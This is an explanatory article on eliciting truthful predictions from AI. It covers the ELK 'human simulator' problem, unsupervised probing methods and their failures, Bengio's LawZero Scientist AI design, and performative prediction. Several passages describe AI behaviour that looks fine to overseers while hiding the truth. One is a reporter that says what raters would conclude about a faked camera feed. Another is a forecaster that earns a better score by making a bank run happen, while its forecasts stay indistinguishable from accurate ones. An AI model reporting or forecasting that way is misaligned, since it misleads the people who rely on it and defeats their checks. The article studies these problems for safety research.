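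Their example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system, the predictor, takes a plan for operating the vault's defences and predicts what the security camera will show. People pick plans whose predicted footage looks good. But a robber might block the camera with a screen that shows a picture of the diamond. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the screen and the theft in its internal state, yet the footage shows the diamond still in the vault.

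The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator translates the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond into words. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the footage.

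| Scene | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft in front of the camera | No | No | No |
| Theft behind a fake screen | None in training | No | Yes |

If people are never fooled in the training scenes, the two reporters give the same answers in all of them and have the same loss under any scoring rule. They differ only when people are fooled, which is when a correct answer matters most. Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If the robber fools the raters in 1% of the training scenes, the human simulator reproduces those wrong labels and gets a lower loss than the direct translator, which answers correctly. The Great Wall example has the same problem, but here nobody can supply better labels.

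Christiano and colleagues consider many ways to favour the direct translator and find a possible failure in each. For example, training could penalise complexity, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the direct translator becomes more complex as the predictor grows, so for a large enough predictor the penalty could favour the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict. A human simulator could get this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories that fit the footage.

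These worst-case arguments show only that training could produce a bad reporter, not that it would. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that many people expect the simple approach to work in practice, because the predictor has already inferred what happened and translating that may be the easiest way to answer. They report that Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible. This disagreement matters for truth prediction because a model trained on checkable statements might learn to predict either truth or what a competent checker would conclude, and we could not tell which from its score on checkable statements.

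### Searching for truth with logic instead of labels

Some researchers have tried to avoid human labels by using the fact that truths do not contradict one another. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced Contrast-Consistent Search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turn a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". They feed both to a language model and record its activations, the numbers in its internal layers. They then subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the answer words do not dominate.

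Next they fit a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability. It gives p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. The language model itself does not change, and the loss for each question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

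Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time. The models' outputs were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels was right 83.7% of the time. When Burns and his co-authors put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt for one of the models, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. This suggests that the activations can contain correct information when the output is wrong.

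However, the loss does not determine which answer is true. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ in the example gives 0.05 again, so a probe that is wrong about everything scores as well as one that is right about everything. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation of the probe's output was more accurate, though they also describe a possible way to choose between the two using statements joined by "and".

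The loss doesn't determine which answers are "true" and which are "false", or ensure that the probe tracks truth at all. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe has a loss of exactly zero if it outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question contains an even number of letters, and the reverse when it contains an odd number.

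The proof does not show that training will find such a probe, so the paper also reports experiments. One experiment added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt containing a film review. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many of them instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the reviewer's. Alice's role is much like that of the simulated human in the vault example.

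Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that the subtraction step removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge. With ordinary prompts, the probes did classify the reviews well, so the method can work if truth stands out.

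### Internal coherence maximization

The 2025 paper by Wen and colleagues uses a stronger form of consistency. In internal coherence maximization, a pretrained model labels a set of statements, and the method searches for labels that predict one another well. The score of a full set of labels is

U = α × (sum of log probabilities) − (number of contradictions).

To get the log probabilities, the model assigns a probability to each statement's current label, with all the other labelled statements as examples in its prompt. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

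Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims. One says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another says the reverse. The other two compare cheating on software tests with writing correct code in the same way. There are 16 ways to label the four claims true or false, and a rule against contradictions leaves four. One of these labels honesty and correct code as more harmless. A model with a normal sense of "harmless" can easily predict those labels from each other, so they score highest.

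With thousands of statements, there are too many combinations of labels to try them all. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, repairing any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score. To avoid getting stuck early, it also occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on. The developers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

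The table shows test accuracy on three of their benchmarks, with Llama 3 models. The GSM8K task is to judge whether solutions to school mathematics problems are correct, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The Alpaca task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies, and each reference label comes from a single human annotator.

| Benchmark | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Coherence | Contrast-Consistent Search |
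|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The researchers write that they first thought these results were too good to be true. They reran the method on unlabeled copies of the data, and one researcher replicated the findings with separate code. Starting from eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately.

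They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another model scored this assistant as highly, on average, as a version trained with human labels, but lower on mathematics and code.

The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because the method had to separate truth from popular error. But people have debunked many common misconceptions in writing, so a pretrained model has probably learned to tell the myth from the correction. It would not have that help with an error nobody has noticed. The researchers also could not check whether Llama's training data included the benchmark, and it may have. All these figures measure accuracy on yes-or-no labels, so they do not show whether a model trained this way would give calibrated probabilities.

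Wen and his co-authors designed one task to make the method fail. The model had to judge which of two poems was better, and the correct answers were the preferences of an imagined person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. Accuracy was no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. The method can bring out only concepts that are already prominent in the pretrained model.

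### Why consistent labels can still be false

Ten unrelated statements and their negations can be labeled true or false in about a million ways. Requiring each statement and its negation to have opposite labels leaves 1,024, and only one of those is correct. If the statements were logically related, consistency would rule out more, but it still wouldn't guarantee correct labels, since a well-constructed novel also has few contradictions.

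People can be consistent and wrong too. In another test by Wen and colleagues, five annotators read pairs of blog posts and guessed which one a man had written. Their labels never contradicted one another, but they were right only 60% of the time on the test pairs. The coherence method was right about 80% of the time.

Logic alone leaves many possible labelings, so internal coherence maximization uses the pretrained model to select among them. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) analyses such methods as a form of regularization, in which the pretrained model acts as a starting assumption about which answers are likely. It classifies the full pipeline as semi-supervised because the pretrained model has already learned from data. The labels therefore still come indirectly from human text.

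*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applied the same method to personas, including typical respondents from different countries. On international survey questions, a model given coherent labels as examples predicted the personas' answers with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for a model given the real answers. The method can therefore find a coherent set of labels for each of several conflicting viewpoints, which is useful for modelling opinion. If the questions were factual, at most one of those sets could be entirely true.

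Christiano and colleagues considered using consistency checks to catch the human simulator, for example by comparing its answers about two nearly identical scenes. They suspected that a bad reporter could always learn to look consistent, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They called this argument far from watertight and left open the possibility that some check would make honest answers the easiest to compute.

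Consistency is more useful when some labels are verified independently. If hotel records establish that a witness spent Tuesday in Paris, her claim to have spent that whole day in Rome must be false, even if nobody investigated the claim. LawZero's design also starts from verified statements. However, Bengio (2025) concedes in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the resulting model might still fail to report some of what it has learned.

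## How does the Scientist AI proposal handle statements nobody can check?

Measurements, proofs and program outputs settle only a small share of the questions people ask. For questions about history, politics or what somebody privately wanted, the only evidence is often what people have said, and they contradict each other. LawZero's design gives no labels to statements that answer such questions, so the model has to infer how probable they are from how well they would explain what people said and what instruments measured.

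Bengio and colleagues set out this design in their 2026 paper on the disinterested predictor. The paper consists of definitions, requirements, informal arguments and a few proofs, and reports no experiments.

### Turning claims into records of who said what

Before training, a program rewrites the raw text as two kinds of records, a step that Bengio's group calls contextualization. A factual observation gives a directly measured value, the output of a program, or a proven statement. Anything else becomes a communication act, which records who wrote what, where, and when. In a November 2025 talk, Bengio called this step the "truthification pipeline", because it turns even a false claim into a true record that somebody made it.

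The table converts three sentences that LawZero and the 2026 paper use as examples.

| Sentence in the source | Record in the training data | What the model has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| "The average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9°F" (from verified measurements) | The average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9°F. | Nothing |
| "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²" | In 2025 the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed a constant upward acceleration of the Earth of 9.8 m/s². | Whether the Earth really accelerates upward |
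| "Red is the best color" | Yoshua Bengio said "Red is the best color". | Whether he prefers red to other colours |

The category depends on the source as well as the wording. If the Zagreb temperature came from a travel blog, the record would only be that the blog gave this figure. Bengio said in his talk that even claims in scientific papers should count as communication acts. Some of the published examples are less strict. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, and the paper does the same with "The Earth orbits the Sun", although neither is a single measurement, a program output or a proof. Bengio and colleagues allow the designers to treat some scientific statements as factual.

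Where the designers draw this line matters because the model has to treat every record as certain. If they record a false statement as a fact, the model gives it a probability of 1, and no other evidence can lower it. Recording the statement as a communication act does much less damage, because the model can still conclude that the speaker was wrong.

The paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no algorithm for it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggested that existing language models could label who said what, when and where, and, with some human oversight, pick out an initial set of facts that 99.9% of people would accept. Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan for a rough early version. This filter would exclude the claim about the Great Wall, because people disagree about it, but would let through any mistake that nearly everybody shares.

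An audience member at Bengio's talk asked whether attackers could exploit this step by planting false text. Bengio answered that only data known to be true would get the factual form. The paper adds that a planted falsehood becomes evidence only that some website published it, and the claim itself is then weighed against other explanations. It concedes that this does not stop attacks on the program that sorts the text or attacks that affect the training data systematically.

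Bengio and colleagues point out that rewriting the data need not make the model worse at language, because the records keep the original text and add information to it. To recover an ordinary next-token prediction, a user could ask for the probability of "the next word in this document is 'rain'", then do the same for every other word. They call this an engineering requirement and have not tested whether current training methods would meet it.

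### The probability the model should give

The paper writes Q(y | x) for the probability that the Predictor gives to a statement y in a context x. The target is the Bayesian posterior

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where D_n is the set of n contextualized records and P_0 is the prior, which says how probable everything is before any data come in.

The prior assigns probabilities to causal models, which are programs that describe how some facts bring about others. For each statement, a causal model lists the other statements that directly affect it and gives a rule, with some random noise, for working out whether it is true. For example, the rule for "the street is wet" might depend on whether it has rained and whether a cleaning truck has passed. Bengio and colleagues have in mind a prior that exponentially favours short programs. In the usual version of this idea, each extra bit of length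 halves the prior probability. A program that is 10 bits longer than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of its probability, and must make the data about a thousand times more likely to end up equally probable.

Bengio gave Wiblin the example of a flat Earth to explain why repetition alone should not persuade such a model. A causal model with a flat Earth easily explains why some people say the Earth is flat, but it needs extra machinery to explain satellite photographs, time zones and lunar eclipses. A causal model with a round Earth and a community that shares a false belief explains all of this more briefly.

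The posterior can still be wrong, because it depends on the prior and the data may be too sparse or misleading. Bengio and colleagues also require that at least one causal model in the collection be correct, and that more data keep providing evidence about which one it is. They defend the first requirement by noting that programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific theory. They assume that nobody has chosen the data to steer the result, and they do not analyze attacks of that kind.

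For a statement nobody can check, training can at best bring the model closer to the posterior. If the posterior is misleading, even a model that matches it perfectly will give misleading answers.

### What the training objective has to do

Training minimises an objective, J, which measures how far the Predictor is from the posterior. The central requirement is that

J(P_n) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q.

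A Predictor with a perfect score therefore gives the posterior probability for every query in a fixed, enormous family. Any sequence of Predictors whose scores approach the minimum must also converge to the posterior.

One formula for J with this property is a weighted average of (Q − P_n)² over all queries, as long as every query has some weight. If the posterior P_n were 0.49 and the Predictor's answer Q were 0.60, that query would contribute 0.0121 before weighting. But nobody can calculate this average, because finding the exact posterior would mean weighing every possible causal model against all the data. A usable objective must have the same minimum but be calculable without P_n.

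Bengio and colleagues narrow down the form of J in a few places. It should be a weighted average of losses on individual queries, with a guaranteed minimum share of the weight on questions about harm. It must not reward a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, a condition they call consequence invariance. They also sketch one way to split it:

J = J_past + J_future.

The first part fits explanations to the existing data. The second makes predictions about the future follow from those explanations. The second part cannot change the explanations, because the method blocks its gradient (the signal training uses to adjust the model) from reaching them. The authors have not yet analysed whether this split satisfies their formal definition of consequence invariance.

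The Scientist AI proposal describes training as removing inconsistencies, such as giving a statement and its negation probabilities that do not add up to 1. False answers can be consistent too, so the training objective J must also account for the data and the prior to have a single minimum.

Bengio told Wiblin that ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the method developers already use to train neural networks, could minimise such an objective, and that the training would not differ much from language model pretraining. The paper doesn't include a formula that would let readers check this.

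### Offering "X is true" as an explanation

A latent statement is one whose truth nobody observes, so the model must infer it. Bengio and colleagues require that whenever somebody asserts X, the possible explanations for the assertion include X itself. Other latent explanations might be that the speaker is lying, repeating a rumour or trying to sell something. The requirement forces the model to give a probability for the claim while it learns to predict who makes it.

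In an invented example, a columnist writes that the mayor secretly opposed the new bridge. Nobody can check what the mayor privately thought. Before the column appears, the model gives the claim a probability of 0.30. It also estimates that this columnist would make such a claim 90% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false.

| Evidence | Calculation | Probability that the claim is true |
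|---|---|---|
| No column | Prior only | 0.30 |
| One column | 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) | 0.49 |
| Two independent columns | 0.3 × 0.9² / (0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.4²) | 0.68 |
| Two columns, the second copied from the first | Same as for one column | 0.49 |

In the third row, the second columnist has the same habits as the first but reached the conclusion separately. In the last row, the second columnist copies whatever the first one writes, so the copy would have appeared whether the claim was true or false and adds no evidence. The dates and sources that contextualization preserves help the model tell these cases apart.

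An ordinary language model trained on the same column only has to estimate the chance that the columnist makes the claim, which is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.55. The Predictor also has to estimate this, but it keeps a separate probability for what the mayor thought.

The example also shows how training can affect a probability that never gets a label. If the model raised the prior probability of the claim from 0.30 to 0.40, its estimate of the chance that the column would appear would rise from 0.55 to 0.60. The column did appear, so the higher value fits the data slightly better. Across millions of records, such small adjustments could teach the model which kinds of claims are usually true. The prior on causal models stops it from adding a special fact to explain every sentence.

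The result depends heavily on the estimates of 90% and 40%. If the columnist repeats false rumours as readily as true ones, both rates are 90%, and the column leaves the probability at 0.30. The model can learn how reliable a columnist is from claims that public records confirm or refute, but private opinions rarely leave such records. It then has to assume that the columnist's errors about private opinions resemble the errors it could detect. The design therefore removes the need to label each statement but requires the model to estimate how closely people's claims follow the facts.

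Bengio and colleagues give two reasons why the model should judge statements nobody can check correctly. First, facts usually cause claims, since people tend to say that a bridge is closed because it is closed. Second, one fact can explain many records. If a chemical compound has a certain property, that fact explains laboratory reports, patents and textbook entries in several languages, while a model that only imitates speakers has to account for each of them separately. They assume that with enough data, such explanations will dominate the posterior.

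This seems plausible for the compound, because experiments would keep contradicting a false claim about it. But a widely shared belief can also explain many records at once. "Most people think the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" explains the repeated claim as briefly as "the wall is visible from the Moon" does. Optics and astronauts' reports can distinguish between these explanations. Without such evidence, the choice depends on the prior and the model's estimates of people's reliability.

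### Averaging over explanations

The Predictor cannot consider every statement that might bear on a question. Even thirty statements can be true or false in more than a billion combinations, and a question may involve far more than thirty. A second trained component, the Explainer, therefore proposes a small set of latent statements relevant to the query. It can also arrange them in a chain or graph that shows which depend on which. The Predictor then supplies the probabilities that these statements are true.

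For a hard question, the system can sample several sets of latent statements, calculate an answer with each and average the answers. This is Monte Carlo averaging, which uses a random sample of a total's parts to estimate the total when it is too large to compute.

In the example of the two columns, the model might not know whether the second columnist copied the first. Suppose it gave copying a 50% chance before either column appeared. Matching columns are more likely if one writer copies the other, so after both appear the probability of copying rises to 61%. Ten sampled explanations might then include six with copying, which give 0.49 each, and four without it, which give 0.68 each. The average is 0.57.

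If the Explainer never proposed copying, all ten samples would give 0.68, and the answer would be too confident. Sampling more explanations of the same kind would not help. The quality of the average therefore depends on whether the Explainer proposes the explanations that matter. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as a separate source of truth.

The Scientist AI proposal compares the Predictor's direct answers to quick intuition and the Explainer's proposals to slow, deliberate reasoning. For a mathematical conjecture, for instance, a direct answer is only an impression, but the Explainer could propose a proof sketch for the Predictor to check step by step. If the steps pass, the probability of the conjecture rises, and the user can read the sketch. During training, the Explainer also directs the Predictor towards the latent statements that are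 most useful for explaining each record.

Bengio expects this structure to give better reasoning than current models' chains of thought, which can sound convincing without supporting the answer. In his design, a chain whose steps do not support its conclusion should produce inconsistent probabilities, which the objective penalises.

### How strong is the accuracy argument?

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor accurate if it approaches the posterior, avoids unjustified confidence and interprets statements as the user means them. They use "proposition" for results they prove from stated assumptions and "claim" for results they support with informal arguments.

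Their first result, Proposition 4.14, concerns "epistemic caution". A Predictor fails at level ρ if its probability is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the posterior is more than ρ away from that same value. With ρ = 0.1, it fails if it gives a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, or a probability below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.10. The proposition is that, with enough training, such failures become vanishingly rare among users' queries.

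The proof relies mainly on Bengio and colleagues' assumption that, as training continues, the share of queries on which the Predictor differs noticeably from the posterior falls to zero. Every failure at ρ = 0.1 involves a difference of more than 0.05, so the share of failures must fall to zero too. Gradient descent may not find the objective's minimum, even if that minimum is the right one, so the assumption needs testing. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even if the assumption holds, the Predictor could be overconfident on unusual queries.

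Proposition 4.16 covers statements whose truth follows from the observed data. This would include a theorem that follows from known axioms, but not a statement about what the mayor thought. For the statements it covers, the Predictor acts as a classifier that answers "true" if its probability is close to 1, "false" if it is close to 0 and "unknown" otherwise. With enough data and computation, the classifier's error rate approaches that of an ideal posterior with unlimited data.

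Claim 4.18 extends the argument to such uncertain statements by considering statements about their probability. Nobody can observe the mayor's opinion, but "the posterior probability that he opposed the bridge is below 0.5" is a mathematical statement that is either true or false. Suppose the Predictor is nearly always within 0.02 of the posterior. If it outputs 0.44, the posterior is almost certainly below 0.5. If it outputs 0.49, the posterior could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.51, so the system should not report which side of 0.5 the posterior is on.

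To use such a margin, the developers have to know how large the Predictor's error is. They can't measure it directly because they don't have the posterior to compare it with. The paper leaves measuring this error to future work. Bengio told Wiblin that he had a recipe for training the system to estimate how much to trust its own answers.

Claim 4.19 combines these results and concludes that the Predictor is accurate. It also assumes that the model has learned what statements mean. If a sentence is ambiguous, the model should not confidently pick the wrong reading. For example, if two readings are equally likely and the posterior probability is 0.9 under one and 0.2 under the other, the model should answer 0.55.

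All these results are about unlimited training, and they don't show how much data or computation a useful Predictor needs. Even a Predictor that is accurate in this sense matches only the posterior. In the example of the two columns, the ideal answer of 0.57 would be on the wrong side of 0.5 if the mayor had secretly loved the bridge.

### Objections and replies

**Factual wording might not work outside science.** Most factual observations in the training data will come from measurements, mathematics and code. The model might therefore learn what "X is true" means for temperatures and theorems but not for private opinions or historical causes. For those opinions and causes, it could revert to predicting what people would say rather than whether the statement is true.

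Bengio and colleagues reply that the latent statements give the model practice in every domain, because it has to estimate whether X is true each time somebody asserts X. The researchers also expect the model to generalise from how language works. A model that has learned what "the mayor", "opposed" and "the bridge" mean in other sentences should be able to interpret a sentence that combines them.

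The Scientist AI proposal describes the model's reliability on such statements as something to test, and suggests comparing pairs of queries that differ only in form. For a popular misconception X, the model should give a high probability to "a typical person would say X" and a low probability to "X is true". Other tests would check whether its answers stay the same when a statement is paraphrased or translated, and whether it rejects contradictions. The first test works only where the testers know the truth, so good results on misconceptions would still leave some doubt about statements nobody can check.

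When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named a version of this problem. He said the meaning of the latent statements might drift during training, and that he had arguments against this but could not completely rule it out. He suggested checking their meaning against a normal language model. This check would catch a model that uses "mayor" in an unusual sense, but it would help less if the model used "true" to mean "what people accept as true", since a normal language model may do the same.

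**Some claims may have no truth value.** Philosophers disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true or false. Bengio and colleagues argue that the training data doesn't have to settle this, because it can record "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'", which is true or false on any view. They don't promise that the Predictor will find moral truth, even if it exists, and they limit their accuracy argument to claims that have a definite truth value.

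This deals with the record but only partly with the latent statement. The program that contextualizes the text still has to determine whether somebody who says "torture is wrong" is making a claim about the world or expressing an attitude, because only a claim gets a latent statement about its truth. Users can avoid this difficulty by asking a narrower question. LawZero notes that the Predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a particular moral principle, and this can have a definite answer even if the question of whether the principle is true does not.

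The Scientist AI proposal acknowledges that exact Bayesian inference is impossible at this scale. It responds that the accuracy results describe a limit that better training should approach, that the Explainer reduces the error on individual queries, and that the system can use wide safety margins or abstain when its uncertainty is large. However, a system with wide margins will often abstain, probably most often on the difficult questions for which people would want it.

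**The model may have knowledge it cannot put into words.** This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In the example of the diamond in the vault, the predictor stores the facts it uses as unlabeled numbers, and nobody knows which numbers represent the diamond.

In LawZero's design, the latent statements are sentences from the start. If a fake screen in front of the camera explains the footage, the Explainer can generate the sentence "a screen is blocking the camera", and the Predictor has to assign it a probability. These probabilities contribute to the final answer, so a made-up rationale should usually do worse in training than one that helps with prediction. Users can also ask whether the diamond is in the room, rather than what a person watching the footage would say.

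Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem. The neural network behind the Predictor could still represent things that never appear as sentences. In his talk, Bengio said that the worst outcome would be a system that answers "unknown" to some questions it could answer. He argued that people can trust its highly confident answers, at least in the limit of unlimited data and computation.

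That conclusion again depends on the factual sentences having their ordinary meaning. If they came to mean what a careful observer would conclude, the Predictor would be a human simulator and could be confidently wrong. Bengio's group expects such a hidden meaning to make the model more complicated and fit the wider data less well. Christiano and his co-authors doubted a similar argument based on simplicity. LawZero's argument has more support because its data includes many paraphrases, measurements and sources, but only experiments can show whether that is enough.

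### What has LawZero built so far?

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 as a nonprofit in Montreal. It had $30 million in initial funding and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He planned to start with open-source models and demonstrate the method well enough to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems.

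Bengio became much more confident over the following year because of theory rather than a working system. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), relaying a Fortune interview, attributes the change to a new line of work rather than any single finding. Bengio told Wiblin that the change came mostly from about eight months of mathematics, turning his earlier intuitions into precise conditions.

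The paper followed in the summer of 2026. LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), called it a "new mathematical framework". Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components of the system. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

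The paper leaves tests of contextualization, caution and the meaning of latent statements to future work. Bengio described two kinds of experiment to Wiblin. LawZero could train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch on the new objective, or continue training a highly capable existing model on contextualized data.

The second option, training an existing model further, costs less for a given level of ability but loses the mathematical guarantees, which require training from scratch. An existing model has already learned to imitate people and perhaps to please them, and further training might only partly undo this. Bengio thinks the approach could still work in practice. He hopes to show that more of this training improves measures of honesty while the model keeps its abilities, and to use that result to argue for the full version. The paper likewise rules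 out starting the real Predictor from a pretrained model but welcomes such experiments as evidence.

LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy at the time of the interview, and Bengio expected government money to bring the total into the hundreds of millions. He considered this enough for a proof of concept but not for a system as large as those the leading companies train. He doesn't expect the new objective to make training much more expensive, since it can use the same kinds of neural network and mostly the same text.

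### Challenges from outside LawZero

Wiblin raised several doubts about whether the design would be competitive. One is an old worry that AI systems limited to answering questions may learn more slowly than systems that act, because they cannot run experiments. Bengio replied that choosing experiments is a separate task from making predictions. A good predictor can estimate how much an experiment would reduce its uncertainty, and another component, with safety checks, could then decide whether to run it.

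Wiblin also pointed out that earlier language models knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page, and needed much extra training to get better at it. A model trained on statements might have the same weakness. Bengio answered that the training data can include records of what other agents did and what happened next, like any other observation. This would teach the model what usually follows from an action, but experiments are needed to find out whether it would match the practical skill of models that learn from their own attempts.

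Wiblin also said that many safety researchers who work on existing systems would put simple fixes first. They argue that if such fixes could cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, they would achieve four times as much as a better design that later removed the last 10%. Bengio answered that the two kinds of work are compatible, and that developing his alternative would cost a fraction of what the companies already spend.

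Wiblin also guessed that current language models represent what is true because this helps them predict text, but that they then distort it in their answers. Bengio agreed, and he sees this as support for his design, since it suggests that representing facts will help a model trained to explain the data.

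## Could a model trained only to predict truth still mislead people?

A forecast can change the event it describes. If a newspaper reports that a bank is likely to fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and works out what happens when developers keep retraining a model on outcomes it has influenced.

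A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if the forecasts can't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes they can't, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

### How a bank run can earn a better score

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the chance of a run on a certain bank. If it publishes a probability p, the actual chance of a run becomes

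f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Only the forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% come out exactly right. Oesterheld and colleagues call these fixed points and count them as the honest reports, because each matches what the forecaster believes once the newspaper has published it. The table applies the Brier score (lower is better) to their formula.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
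|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecast with the best Brier score is that a run on the bank is certain. This slightly overstates the risk, but publishing it makes a run more than nine times as likely as publishing the accurate forecast of 10% would. It scores well because publishing it makes the outcome easy to predict. Even if the system could publish only accurate forecasts, 10% and 90% would score the same, so the Brier score would give it no reason to prefer 10%, under which the bank probably survives.

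Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this weakness in some situations, including some where only one forecast is accurate. They also show that if the link between forecasts and outcomes is smooth and drawn at random from a broad range of possibilities, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

The size of the error depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an event whose probability moves towards the forecast. Suppose the chance starts at 30% and moves a quarter of the way to the forecast. The forecaster then gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 20%, which lowers the actual chance to 27.5%, so the report is off by 7.5 percentage points. For yes-or-no questions, a bound by Oesterheld and colleagues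 limits the error to the strength of the influence (0.25) times the report's distance from 50% (30 points). The error here is the largest that bound allows.

Chan also considers fining forecasters when an audit finds that they misreported. Larger fines bring the forecaster's best report closer to the truth, but with a strictly proper scoring rule, no finite fine makes honesty optimal unless the chance starts at 0%, 50% or 100%. It is unclear how anyone would fine an AI system.

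A scoring rule can be designed to bring the best-scoring report as close to accurate as developers like, but Oesterheld and colleagues show that this works only for questions with two outcomes. The rule also has to penalise errors at some probabilities enormously more than errors at others, so a model trained with it might predict well near two thirds but poorly near one half. If several forecasts would be accurate, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest of them.

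### Scoring forecasts without their effects

Ordinary retraining avoids some of this. The newspaper publishes a forecast, records what happens, and fits the next forecast to those outcomes as if they were fixed. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the outcomes its own use produces. In the bank example, a newspaper that starts at 50% moves to 47.6% and eventually settles at 10%, while one that starts at 70% moves to 71.8% and eventually settles at 90%.

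*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that a large class of learning algorithms, called "no-regret" algorithms, reaches a stable state of this kind, possibly a randomised one, however people respond to the forecasts. In the long run, these algorithms do about as well on average as the best fixed choice in hindsight. Nothing in this process steers towards the bank run or away from it. A good track record wouldn't reveal the problem, since a forecast of 90% is perfectly calibrated if it causes runs 90% of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape outcomes while its forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from accurate ones.

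Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring an oracle's answer only when nobody reads it. An oracle here is an AI system that can only answer questions. Most of the time, people read its answer and it gets no reward. Occasionally, at random, a device hides the answer, and an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. The oracle therefore can't raise its score by influencing readers.

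They tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was published, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. For example, it learned to predict 6 for a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw the forecast. Publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, but only because publishing it would have raised the profit to 10.5.

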